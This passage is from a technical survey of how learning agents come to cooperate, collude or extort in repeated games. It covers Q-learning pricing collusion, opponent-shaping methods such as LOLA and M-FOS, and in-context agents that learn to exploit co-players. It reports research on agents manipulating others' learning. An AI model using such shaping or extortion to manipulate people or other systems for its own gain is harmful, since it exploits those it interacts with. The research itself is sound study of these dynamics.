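*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning agents that had separate tables with people playing the same games. Players earned 25 each when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. The payoff for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. People's games ended at random, with the chance of continuing after each round equal to the discount factor. The agents remembered one, two or three rounds, and each setting had 1,000 runs. Training normally ended when neither agent's policy had changed for 100 million rounds.

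The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative, first for agents with a memory of one round and then for people. In this baseline, the agents tried each entry in their own tables about 20 times on average through exploration alone.

| Discount factor | Payoff 32: agents / people | Payoff 40: agents / people | Payoff 48: agents / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
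| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.9 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the agents in all twelve settings, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The figures for people include rounds when they were still learning, while those for the agents come from 1,000 rounds after training. The ratio in the theorem's condition is 1 for the payoffs used here, which places them between the first two columns, where the ratio is 2.6 (for a payoff of 32) and 0.67 (for a payoff of 40).

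More exploration pushed cooperation rates closer to the extremes. At a discount factor of 0.95, Kasberger and colleagues raised the average number of exploratory tries per entry from 20 to 1,000. Cooperation rose from 55% to 85% with a payoff of 40, slightly above the human rate, but fell from 38% to 8% with a payoff of 32. This fits the fact that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium in the first game but not in the second. A better-informed agent is more likely to discover when defecting would raise its payoff. Memory had less effect than the payoff or the discount factor. In the baseline, agents with longer memories often cooperated less.

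The agents also cooperated differently from people. When the discount factor was at least 0.9 and the payoff at least 40, between 83% and 95% of people used some form of tit for tat or grim trigger. The agents almost never learned grim trigger. With a payoff of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, 64% of them learned the alternating policy from the example above, which cooperates only after mutual defection. Only 10% learned win-stay, lose-shift. The alternating policy became more common as the discount factor rose from 0.9 to 0.95, which helps explain why cooperation fell from 66% to 60%. With much more exploration, win-stay, lose-shift became the most common policy in the games that favoured cooperation.

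These results depended on the agents keeping the same partner throughout training. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched agents at random within groups of ten, as in the experiments with people, cooperation stayed below 10% except at a discount factor of 0.95 with a payoff of 40 or 48. The alternating policy disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from forms of grim trigger.

### Do pricing algorithms really learn to collude?

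Two competing firms also face a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning. The firms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then prices gradually recovered.

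den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that this kind of learning is too slow and unreliable to be a practical threat. They studied a version with only two prices, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and found two causes of delay.

The first is exploration. If a tit-for-tat player makes a random move with probability ε, *a* − *b* shrinks from 1 to 1 − ε, so its co-player has less reason to cooperate. In the two-price game, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only when ε is below 0.29. In the main simulation, ε started at 1 and took 12,308 rounds to fall to that level.

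By then, most agents had learned to defect. To learn the value of mutual cooperation, both had to cooperate at random in the same round, which had a probability of ε²/4. That probability was about 2% when the equilibrium appeared and less than 0.01% by round 40,000. The two agents also had to change their policies at nearly the same time, because an agent that started cooperating alone lost reward and tended to switch back. In 41% of 1,000 runs, both agents ended with win-stay, lose-shift. When den Boer and colleagues made exploration fall 100 times faster, the share of runs that ended in either win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger dropped from 46% to 1%.

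Calvano and colleagues' agents chose among 15 prices and needed about a million rounds to learn to collude, or 114 years if prices change every hour. The firms also discount future profits by a factor of 0.95 per round, so profits 1,000 rounds ahead count for less than 10⁻²² of their value. The June 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* therefore concludes that Q-learning finds collusion only on "timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". It adds that the firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which would itself suggest an explicit agreement.

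Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, addresses the problem of speed with soft actor-critic, a policy-gradient method that also learns the values of actions. The method can reach collusion within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices, which cuts the training time by a factor of about 20. In 36% of the cases tested, the other firm's punishment made a one-round price change unprofitable. Both firms still use the same algorithm, however, so the objection about coordination remains.

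Evidence from real markets suggests that pricing algorithms may be able to raise profit margins within a few years. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years after nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but changed little when only one station did. However, the stations' algorithms may not have used Q-learning, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that firms widely use it for pricing.

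Agents can charge high prices without having learned to punish each other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can lock in high prices when they stop experimenting, and identifies incomplete learning as one cause. These firms may not have discovered that undercutting would be more profitable, much like the players that share a table in the example above.

### Why the two methods behave differently

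In the Q-learning example, the chance of cooperating after mutual defection jumped from 0 to 1 as soon as one stored value fell below another. Both players switched together, so each received 1 for its first cooperative move. A policy-gradient agent changes its behaviour gradually instead. If it tries cooperating while its co-player almost always defects, it usually receives −1, so the next update makes cooperation less likely.

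Q-learning also preserves old estimates. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) compares agents that update only the value of the action they took with agents that update the values of all actions after every round. When agents update only the action they took, their estimate for the high price comes from rounds in which both firms charged it. That estimate does not change while the firms compete, so they can return to high prices later. Agents that update every action also calculate what the high price would have earned while the other firm was competing. They lower their estimate accordingly, and collusion ends. An ordinary policy gradient has a similar effect because it evaluates cooperation against the co-player's current behaviour.

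Q-learning agents can also escape defection because of their initial values. An agent that starts with an optimistic value for cooperation will try it once defection has yielded less than it expected. A policy-gradient agent starts with probabilities of cooperating instead, and a high starting probability does not keep it cooperating if the gradient points towards defection. Q-learning agents that explore a lot do not need this optimism, though. Kasberger and colleagues started their Q-tables at roughly the value of earning 6 per round, which is less than the lowest payoff in the game, and found similar strategies with five other sets of initial values.

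In Q-learning, the experimenter usually sets the amount of exploration, so agents keep trying both moves even after they prefer one. Policy-gradient agents explore through the randomness of their own policies, which fades as they settle on defection unless the training objective rewards randomness. Soft actor-critic's objective does, and like Q-learning, the method estimates the value of the best policy, not only of the current one. Frick's results therefore suggest that cooperation depends more on how agents explore and which policy's value they estimate than on whether they use a policy-gradient method.

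## When does an agent learn to extort a co-player that is learning?

An agent that maximises only its own reward can learn to extort a naive learner if training includes the effect of the agent's play on what its co-player learns, which the ordinary policy gradient leaves out. This can happen even if the agent starts out always defecting. Researchers call this kind of influence "shaping". *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines it as acting to manipulate a co-player's learning and its later behaviour.

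### Reward over the co-player's whole learning

Let θ stand for the agent's policy and ψ for the co-player's. The two play an episode, the co-player takes one step along its own gradient, they play another episode, and so on. Let ψₘ be the co-player's policy after *m* updates and J(θ, ψₘ) the agent's return against it. The shaping objective is the agent's total over the whole series of episodes:

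**S(θ) = Σₘ J(θ, ψₘ), with ψₘ₊₁ = ψₘ + η · ∂J′(θ, ψₘ)/∂ψₘ**

Here J′ is the co-player's return and η is its step size. The agent's policy affects each term of the sum directly, through its moves in that episode. It also affects every term after the first through ψₘ, because the co-player arrived at that policy by playing against θ. The gradient of a single term is therefore

**dJ(θ, ψₘ)/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂ψₘ) · (dψₘ/dθ)**

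A naive learner uses only ∂J/∂θ. The product term multiplies how much the agent gains when the co-player's policy changes by how much the agent's play causes that change.

A simplified game shows what this objective favours. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability *a* after the co-player cooperated and never after it defected, while the co-player cooperates with probability *q* in every round. In a long game with almost no discounting, their average payoffs per round are

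**agent: q(2 − a)**

**co-player: q(2a − 1)**

For any fixed *q*, the agent earns more by lowering *a*, so the ordinary gradient pushes *a* towards 0. But the co-player raises *q* only if *a* is above 1/2, and raises it faster when *a* is higher. The best *a* balances faster learning by the co-player against a larger share for the agent afterwards. The table gives the best *a* for a co-player that starts at *q* = 0 and has a step size of 0.1, with payoffs averaged over the whole series.

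| Episodes in the series | Best *a* | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Agent's payoff with tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 240 | 0.625 | 1.26 | 0.23 | 0.98 |

In the shortest series, the agent does best with tit for tat, because a less generous strategy would slow the co-player's learning too much. It does best by extorting with χ = 2.5 over 60 episodes and χ = 5.5 over 240. A larger step size has the same effect as a longer series. An agent trained this way should therefore extort more harshly when its objective covers more of the co-player's learning.

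In this form of training, θ changes only after a whole series, and each new series begins with a new naive learner. The agent therefore adapts more slowly than its co-player, like the hosts that extorted their symbionts.

### Looking one update ahead

The earliest of these methods, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), considers only the co-player's next update. Foerster and colleagues replaced J(θ, ψ) with J(θ, ψ + Δψ), the agent's return after the co-player has taken one naive step Δψ. For small steps, this is approximately J + Δψ · ∂J/∂ψ. Since Δψ depends on θ, the agent's update gains an extra term:

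**change in θ = δ · [∂J/∂θ + η · (∂J/∂ψ) · (∂²J′/∂θ∂ψ)]**

where δ is the agent's step size. The second derivative measures how a change in the agent's policy alters the co-player's gradient. In the simplified game it equals 2, and ∂J/∂*q* is 2 − *a*, so LOLA changes *a* in proportion to −*q* + 2η(2 − *a*). If both players always defect, *a* and *q* are 0 and the ordinary gradient for *a* is 0 as well. The extra term is 4η, so *a* starts to rise.

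Calculating this term requires the co-player's payoffs and policy parameters, but Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from observed moves. With exact gradients and the payoffs used here, a LOLA agent averaged 0.72 per round against a naive learner, which averaged 0.46. The naive learner still earned far more than naive learners earn against each other.

Meulemans and colleagues extended the look-ahead to 20 updates. They then fixed one of the resulting policies and paired it with a new naive learner. The fixed policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation.

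### Longer horizons

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained a memory-one policy to maximise its total return while a learner made 50 updates against it. The policy stayed fixed during those updates, and the learner started from a random policy each time. One version of the training differentiated through all 50 updates. Another tried 256 slightly altered copies of the policy and moved towards those that earned more, which required no access to the learner's internal workings.

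In tests on twelve two-player games, the method did as well as the best alternative strategy in eleven. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did significantly better than every alternative, including tit for tat and LOLA. That result alone does not establish extortion, since a policy could also outperform tit for tat by getting learners to cooperate sooner.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, let the agent's policy change during the series. Their method, M-FOS, trains a neural network that maps both players' latest policies to the agent's policy for the next episode. The objective covers 100 updates by the co-player. In the payoffs used here, M-FOS averaged 1.49 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −0.14. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which can never earn less than 0.

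Lu and colleagues got those figures by training the network with PPO. When they used a genetic algorithm instead, M-FOS averaged 1.26 and the naive learner 0.31. The choice of training method mattered even more against a LOLA agent. M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA, averaging 1.27 to LOLA's −0.09, while training with PPO led to near-mutual cooperation, with averages of 0.97 for M-FOS and 0.98 for LOLA.

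Shaping can also lead to cooperation. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, M-FOS exploited its co-players when it maximised its own reward, but shaped them towards full cooperation when its objective was the average reward of all players.

Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, also let the agent's policy change, but only in small steps. They trained a neural network to estimate the long-term value of the two players' current policies:

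**V(current policies) = J(current policies) + γ · V(policies after the next update)**

Here γ discounts later updates instead of later rounds. The agent follows the gradient of V, which includes the effects of its own future learning and the co-player's. In a tournament of learning methods, this agent used zero-determinant extortion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

Meulemans and colleagues derive all four methods from one general problem, in which the agent chooses how its own policy will change while the co-player learns. The methods differ in which changes they allow and how far ahead they look.

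| Method | How the agent's policy changes | Co-player updates in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | One gradient step at a time | 1 |
| Good Shepherd | Stays fixed throughout the series | 50 |
| M-FOS | Can change completely after each episode | 100 |
| Meta-Value Learning | Small steps along the gradient of V | All later updates, discounted |

### The way out of permanent defection

Meulemans and colleagues studied shaping without sampling noise by computing the return of memory-one policies with an exact formula. They started a batch of naive learners from random policies and differentiated the agent's total reward through all the learners' updates. The agent played the same policy in every episode of a series, so it could not respond to a learner's progress. It could still learn to shape, because the gradient included the effect of its policy on the learners' updates.

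Across 32 seeds, the agents learned to extort the naive learners into unfair cooperation, even when they started from permanent defection, where two naive learners would remain.

The escape begins with one of the agent's five cooperation probabilities. The table shows what happens when a permanent defector slightly raises each one. The agent's own move again comes first.

| Probability of cooperating | Effect of raising it from 0 |
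|---|---|
| In the first round | Gives the co-player 2 whatever it does |
| After CC or CD | None, because a permanent defector never reaches these outcomes |
| After DC | Rewards the co-player for cooperating |
| After DD | Rewards the co-player for defecting |

Only increasing the probability of cooperating after DC encourages a naive learner to cooperate. Cooperating in the first round or after DD lowers the agent's payoff by 1 without encouraging cooperation, so the gradient would lower those probabilities if they were not already 0. Meulemans and colleagues checked this numerically for agents that trained partly against naive learners and partly against each other. With probabilities restricted to between 0 and 1, only the probability of cooperating after DC had a nonzero gradient.

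The agent benefits from this change long before it returns enough cooperation to make cooperating worthwhile for the co-player. In the simplified game, a co-player that starts at *q* = 0.5 and faces a permanent defector lowers *q* after every episode. If the agent raises *a* from 0 to 0.1, *q* falls a fifth more slowly. The agent's payoff for a given *q* drops by 5%, but the co-player keeps cooperating for longer. If the steps are small and the series is long enough for *q* to reach 0, the agent's total reward rises by about 19%. The gradient therefore points away from permanent defection from the start, so the agent doesn't have to discover a complete extortion strategy all at once.

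Once the agent sometimes cooperates after DC, the outcomes CC and CD also start to occur. Cooperating after CC then rewards the co-player's cooperation too, while cooperating after CD would reward its defection. This leads the agent towards the pattern of an extortion strategy.

### How close the policies come to zero-determinant extortion

Meulemans and colleagues compared 64 trained policies with 64 random ones. They fitted Press and Dyson's formulas to each policy's four cooperation probabilities after the first round by adjusting the extortion factor χ and scale φ, then measured the remaining difference as the sum of squared errors. The formulas fitted the trained policies well but not the random ones.

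The comparison allowed only values of χ from 1 upwards, which rules out permanent defection because its squared error is then at least 0.5. Tit for tat still fits perfectly, so a good fit does not by itself show that a policy is unfair. The evidence of unfairness is the unequal rewards that the agents and naive learners received. Random policies are also a weak baseline, because few of them reward cooperation strongly.

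There are two reasons not to expect an exact match with Press and Dyson's formulas. First, the formulas apply to infinitely long games without discounting, whereas Meulemans and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999. Second, the shaping objective counts the reward from every episode while the co-player is still learning, but zero-determinant extortion concerns the payoff after learning has finished. An agent can therefore gain by departing from the formulas if this makes naive learners cooperate sooner.

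### Exploitation by a changing policy

In a long game, a fixed extorter never pushes its co-player's average payoff below that of mutual defection. M-FOS pushed naive learners below that payoff, so it must have used something other than fixed extortion. Lu and colleagues found that it played tit for tat until the naive learner was cooperative enough. It then switched repeatedly between an extortion-like policy and defection, which made the learner's policy swing back and forth.

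The simplified game shows why switching works. Suppose *q* starts at 0.9 and the co-player's step size is 0.1. The agent plays tit for tat for one episode, and both players average 0.9 per round. The co-player's update raises *q* to 1. In the next episode the agent always defects, so it earns 2 per round and the co-player earns −1. The co-player lowers *q* back to 0.9, just as the agent returns to tit for tat. Over the two episodes, the agent averages 1.45 per round and the co-player −0.05. Each of the co-player's updates would have helped against the policy it had just faced, but the agent has already switched policies.

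To remove this delay, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a co-player that could see the agent's next policy and took a thousand gradient steps in response before playing. M-FOS still averaged 1.29, about as much as a χ = 3 extorter earns from a co-player that always cooperates. The two players' payoffs were now related nearly linearly, in M-FOS's favour, as in zero-determinant extortion. The same method had thus learned both to exploit a slow learner's delay and to extort a co-player that had no delay.

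Cooijmans and colleagues similarly distinguish exploiting how a co-player learns from using a fixed policy that contains a threat. Cooperation is the best reply to a fixed extorter, but an agent that changes its policy can get a learner to cooperate even when cooperation is no longer a good reply. The learner may then do worse than if it had never cooperated.

An agent can also use both approaches in one series. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents with recurrent networks on sampled games. These agents kept the naive learners' defection rate low at first, then exploited the learners' cooperation towards the end. Teaching a co-player to defect does the agent little harm late in a series, because few episodes remain in which the co-player could retaliate.

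### What happens when the policy stops changing

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cooperation depended on the agent's final policy or on how its policy had changed. Its method, DUOS, trains a neural network to act as the agent's learning rule. After each 20-round episode, the network receives the agent's payoff table, its current policy and a summary of the episode, including how often the co-player cooperated after each outcome. The network then adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation.

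DUOS starts every series with a random policy. Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise DUOS's return over series of up to 100 episodes. At first, naive learners and copies of DUOS each made up 40% of its training partners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later training added co-players trained to exploit DUOS. After training, DUOS plays without access to the co-player's policy, parameters or payoffs. The naive learner in the final test took larger steps than any in its training.

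At the start of the test, both players cooperated in about half the rounds. After 50 episodes, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed each series with the naive learner starting from the same initial policy, but with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first episode. The payoffs in the table use the same scale as Press and Dyson's simulations, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1.

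| Result | DUOS keeps changing | DUOS frozen at its final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation, last episode | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff per round, last episode | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's payoff per round, whole series | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Naive learner's payoff per round, whole series | 0.900 | 1.145 |

The naive learner learned mostly to defect against the final policy, but an effective extorter should have taught it to cooperate. It also earned more than it had against the changing policy. Over the original series, it earned less than the mutual-defection payoff of 1 per round. In the last episode, when it cooperated most, it earned only about 0.56 per round, as inferred from the cooperation rates and DUOS's payoff.

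The result held for all five trained versions of DUOS, each of which played 128 series. The final policy therefore could not have produced the cooperation by itself, but a policy DUOS used earlier in a series might still have been extortionate. The frozen test also started with a learner that was not yet cooperating, so it does not show how long an already cooperative learner would have kept cooperating.

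## How can extortion arise within a single episode, without a special learning rule?

Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to extort a co-player that adapts during the episode. The shaping methods described so far needed an objective that covered many episodes, because a naive learner changes its behaviour only when it updates its weights between episodes. A co-player that learns in context changes its behaviour from round to round, so an agent can influence it and benefit within the same episode. Weis and colleagues used this difference as the basis for their experiments.

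### Why the ordinary gradient is enough

Suppose an agent cooperates in round 10, and this makes its co-player more cooperative for the rest of a 100-round game. The ordinary policy gradient counts all later reward in the episode, so it credits the extra reward to the move in round 10.

Naive learners are harder to influence than in-context learners, partly because they learn from batches. In the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, a naive learner updates on 16 parallel games, so a single move has only a small effect on the update, and that effect then shows up in all 16 of the next games. They had to derive a new form of the policy gradient that weights these effects correctly. This problem doesn't arise with an in-context learner, because it responds directly to the game it is playing.

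Weis and colleagues argue that a single network can be both a naive learner and a learning-aware agent. Within an episode it adapts quickly to its co-player, which makes it open to extortion. Over many episodes its weights change slowly, and it can learn to extort others this way. The designer doesn't have to specify how the co-player learns or divide the agents into naive and learning-aware types.

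### The agents and their training

The simplest co-players follow fixed memory-one policies, with each of the five cooperation probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The learning agents are the recurrent networks described earlier, which play games of 100 rounds. They receive no label identifying the co-player, so they must infer what kind of player it is from its moves.

| Experiment | Agent in training | Its co-players |
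|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | A new agent | Random fixed policies |
| Step 2 | Another new agent | The agent from step 1, with its weights frozen |
| Mixed pool | All learning agents | Another learning agent in half the episodes, a random fixed policy in the other half |

Weis and colleagues ran each experiment with two learning methods. The first was advantage actor-critic (A2C), with a discount factor of 0.99. The second was a new method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict the co-player's next move, the next reward and the agent's own next move from the history so far. The network therefore works both as a simulator of the game and as a model of how the agent usually plays.

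To choose a move, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after cooperating and after defecting. The average simulated reward gives an estimate Q for each move. The agent then plays according to

**π(a | x) = p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a)) / Z**

where *x* is the history, *a* is the move, p(a | x) is the probability the network predicts for that move, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Moves with a higher Q become more likely than the network predicted. The formula is the best compromise between a high Q and staying close to the predicted policy, and a larger β gives more weight to Q. Because the simulated co-player reacts to the agent's moves, Q includes any change in the co-player's behaviour over those 15 rounds.

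Before training, Weis and colleagues generate 200,000 games between random memory-one policies. In each of the 30 training phases, a network with fresh random weights learns to predict all the games collected so far. The agent then uses the formula to play 20,000 new games, which are added to the collection. The next network learns to predict these improved moves, so the formula can build on the improvement.

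Weis and colleagues give β as 0.01, which would make each step very small with these payoffs. If one move is worth 1 more than the other, the formula would multiply its odds by e^0.01, or about 1.01. Thirty such steps would raise its probability only from 50% to about 57%. The agents changed far more than that, so the Q values may have been on a larger scale, or 0.01 may be the value of 1/β.

PPI is a practical version of a theory that several of the same researchers set out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). In that theory, agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they treat themselves as part of the world they model. Training reaches a stable point when an agent's model correctly predicts the games that its own policy produces. That model can still be wrong about moves the agent never makes, so the agent may settle on a policy because it misjudges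 the alternatives.

### Learning to recognise a fixed co-player

In a long game against the random fixed policies, always defecting earns an average of 1 per round and always cooperating earns 0. An agent that had to choose one of the two for every co-player would defect. An agent can do better by finding out how each co-player responds, because with some of them cooperating earns more than defecting.

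If the agent knew its co-player's five probabilities, choosing a reply would be fairly easy. The best reply to a memory-one policy in a long game also depends only on the last round, so the agent would have 16 candidates, each specifying whether to cooperate or defect after each of the four outcomes. But the agent has to learn the probabilities while it plays, and testing a response by cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 each time.

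Five responses from a co-player can be enough to make cooperation the better choice for a learning agent. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability *a* after the agent cooperates and *b* after it defects, and both probabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent has tried a move *n* times and the co-player cooperated in response *k* times, the best estimate of the corresponding probability is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the co-player cooperated after all three of the agent's cooperative moves and defected after both of its defections, the estimates are 4/5 for *a* and 1/4 for *b*, a difference of 0.55. At a discount factor of 0.99, cooperating is the better choice when the difference is above 0.505.

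In step 1, Weis and colleagues trained a PPI agent only against random fixed policies, then tested it against particular ones. Within an episode, the agent quickly switched to the best response to the policy it faced. A2C agents learned to do the same. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this kind of improvement as a key property of in-context reinforcement learning and excludes some methods that lack it.

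### Training a new agent against the frozen learner

The step 1 agent had learned to respond to co-players whose policies never change. In step 2, Weis and colleagues froze its weights and trained a new agent only against it. The frozen agent still adapts within each episode, but it starts the next one with no memory of what happened, so it can't learn to resist a co-player that has exploited it thousands of times.

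Freezing the weights also makes the new agent's task easier. The frozen agent always reacts to a given history with the same probabilities, so the new agent faces an unchanging environment, where standard reinforcement learning works well. The new agent only has to find the play that earns the most, which can be extortion if the frozen agent rewards co-players that seem responsive.

An exploiter can gain from an agent that uses the counting rule. After the five responses above, the counting agent starts cooperating and has no further reason to test defection, so its estimate of *b* stays at 1/4. It keeps cooperating as long as its estimate of *a* is above 0.755, so the exploiter needs to return only about three in four of the agent's cooperative moves. The exploiter then averages about 1.24 per round and the counting agent about 0.52. If the exploiter had first punished more defections, the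 counting agent would have a lower estimate of *b* and would keep cooperating in return for even less cooperation.

With both learning methods, the new agent learned to exploit a frozen agent of the same type. The new PPI agent earned about 0.9 per round and the new A2C agent about 1.25, while mutual cooperation gives each player 1. The 1.25 is unrelated to the 1.24 in the counting example. Weis and colleagues describe the PPI result as unfair cooperation, in which the new agent gained at the frozen agent's expense.

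The PPI exploiter might not have earned more than its average of 0.9 by trying for mutual cooperation. It can earn 1 per round that way only if the frozen agent cooperates from the start, and the frozen agent needs some rounds to learn that cooperating earns it more. A zero-determinant extorter with χ = 3, for example, also earns 0.9 if its co-player cooperates in 70% of rounds, while the co-player earns 0.3.

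Weis and colleagues suggest that the gap between the methods may arise because the frozen PPI agent is harder to exploit than the frozen A2C agent, or because A2C found a better way to exploit its co-player. Their experiments can't separate these explanations, because each new agent faced a frozen agent trained with its own method. Training a new agent with each method against the other method's frozen agent would show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

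A2C also looks further ahead than PPI, which could give it an advantage. A PPI agent's simulations stop after 15 rounds. In step 2, the A2C agent's training credited each move with all later reward in the episode, and at a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 70 rounds later still counts for about half as much as an immediate one. A2C can therefore directly reward an agent for building up a co-player's cooperation early and exploiting it much later.

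### Are both exploiters extorting?

Extortion requires that the exploiter keep the larger share of the gains and that cooperation be its co-player's best reply, so a high reward alone is not enough to show it. Meulemans and colleagues fitted their trained policies to Press and Dyson's formulas, but Weis and colleagues do not report doing this for either exploiter, so their evidence comes from the rewards and the course of play.

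Each player's average reward is twice the other player's cooperation rate, minus its own, so the exploiter's reward bounds what the frozen agent can have earned.

| Exploiter | Its reward per round | Possible reward of the frozen agent |
|---|---|---|
| PPI | 0.9 | −0.45 to 1.05 |
| A2C | 1.25 | −0.63 to 0.5 |

The A2C exploiter certainly earned much more than its co-player. Weis and colleagues report that the PPI exploiter also got the larger share, though the figure of 0.9 alone would not prove this. In both cases the range extends below 0, where the frozen agent would have done better by never cooperating.

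*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) uses a stricter definition, under which a strategy is extortionate only if it earns more than the mutual cooperation payoff when the other player makes its best reply. The PPI exploiter's average of 0.9 is below that payoff, which is 1 per round, although it could have earned more than 1 per round once the frozen agent had adapted. The A2C exploiter's 1.25 is high enough, but it counts as extortion only if the frozen agent was making its best reply.

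Their experiment also shows why it can matter how much of the history a co-player sees. People met a new partner in every round of a game in which one side could extort the other by cooperating often enough to keep the other side cooperating. When the potential victims saw how often their partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, 10 of the 29 potential extorters earned more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. When the victims saw only their partner's last move, none of the 27 did. In that game, a player who cooperates three times in four can build a reputation for it only if others see more than the last move. An in-context learner has a record of its co-player's moves over the whole episode.

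Even someone who knew both players' rewards could not tell whether cooperation was the best reply. Suppose 95 rounds remain after the counting agent has seen its first five responses. A steady exploiter cooperates in 72 of those rounds, spread evenly, and would punish any defection. A late exploiter cooperates in the first 72 and defects in the last 23. The counting agent cooperates throughout in both cases, because its estimate depends on how often the exploiter cooperated, not when. The average rewards are therefore the same in both cases, about 1.24 for the exploiter and 0.52 for the counting agent.

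Only the steady exploiter is extorting, because cooperation is the best reply to it until the final round. Against the late exploiter, the counting agent should stop cooperating 23 rounds before the end. The late exploiter succeeds because the counting agent assumes its co-player's policy never changes. This strategy is closer to how M-FOS and DUOS took advantage of naive learners, by changing policy before the learner caught up.

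The order of play gives some reason to treat the two trained exploiters differently. Weis and colleagues describe the PPI agent's policy as a fairly regular form of extortion. The A2C agent's exploitation was irregular, which they take as a sign of a "complex adversarial strategy" against that particular frozen agent. "Extortion" therefore fits the PPI exploiter better, even though it earned less. "Exploitation" is the safer word for the A2C exploiter, because nobody has shown that cooperating was in the frozen agent's interest.

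Training against a frozen network often produces strategies of this irregular kind. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new agents against fixed opponents in games between simulated robots. The new agents reliably won with seemingly random behaviour, after less than 3% of their opponents' training time. Further training protected an opponent from the agent that had beaten it, but a new agent trained in the same way could beat it again. The new agents exploited weaknesses that their opponents had not revealed when playing against agents similar to themselves.

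Testing an exploiter against other frozen agents could help tell the two apart. Extortion should work on most agents that learn to seek reward in context, because they earn more by cooperating with an extortioner. A strategy that depends on one network's quirks may fail against another network trained the same way from a different seed. Freezing the exploiter and training a new agent against it would also help. If the new agent learned to cooperate and still earned less than the exploiter, the exploiter's strategy would fit the definition of extortion.

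One result suggests that the A2C exploiters also rewarded cooperation to some extent. When Weis and colleagues trained two of them against each other, both at first became more cooperative, as the PPI exploiters did. That would be surprising if each had learned only how to take advantage of one frozen network.

### Early episodes in the mixed pool

In the mixed pool, an agent meets a fixed policy half the time and another learning agent the other half, so it can't use the same strategy in every episode. Weis and colleagues examined episodes from early in this training, before the agents' behaviour had settled. They used phase 8 of 30 for PPI and training iteration 70,000 for A2C.

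Against another learning agent, both kinds of agent opened with what Weis and colleagues interpret as attempted extortion, and cooperation then increased during the episode. Once an agent identified its co-player as a fixed policy that did not respond like tit for tat, it mostly defected. Such a co-player gives too little in return for cooperation and, unlike a learning agent, can't be taught to give more.

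The agents can tell learning agents from fixed policies after only a few rounds. Suppose learning agents always return cooperation and punish defection. A random fixed policy that reacts only to the agent's last move has a 1 in 4 chance of returning three cooperative moves in a row and a 1 in 3 chance of punishing two defections, so it gives all five responses 1 time in 12. Since the two types of co-player are equally common, an agent that sees these responses can be about 92% sure that it is facing a learning agent. Early in training, real learning agents respond less predictably, so identifying them takes longer.

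The rise in cooperation does not by itself prove that the agents were extorting each other, because two cautious agents that cooperated only after seeing evidence of reciprocity would also cooperate more as the episode went on. Step 2 supports the extortion interpretation, since PPI agents there learned to extort a co-player that adapts in context. A more direct test would change one agent's opening moves and measure the effect on its co-player's later cooperation.

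Meulemans and colleagues saw the reverse order of events with naive learners, whom their agents exploited only towards the end of a series. In the mixed pool, the other learning agent can respond within a few rounds and is also under pressure to extort. With further training, the learning agents cooperated more and more with each other until this became their normal behaviour.

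## Why can extortion on both sides turn into cooperation?

Two extorters that keep learning from each other can come to cooperate, because each has made cooperation the other's best reply. An extorter gets its unfair share only if it keeps its policy fixed while its co-player adapts. When both adapt, each earns more by cooperating more often, and they can eventually share the gains equally.

### How two extorters draw each other into cooperation

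Suppose two χ = 3 extorters meet. If neither learns, they soon stop cooperating and never resume. But each does better by cooperating with the other, so the ordinary policy gradient moves both towards more cooperation.

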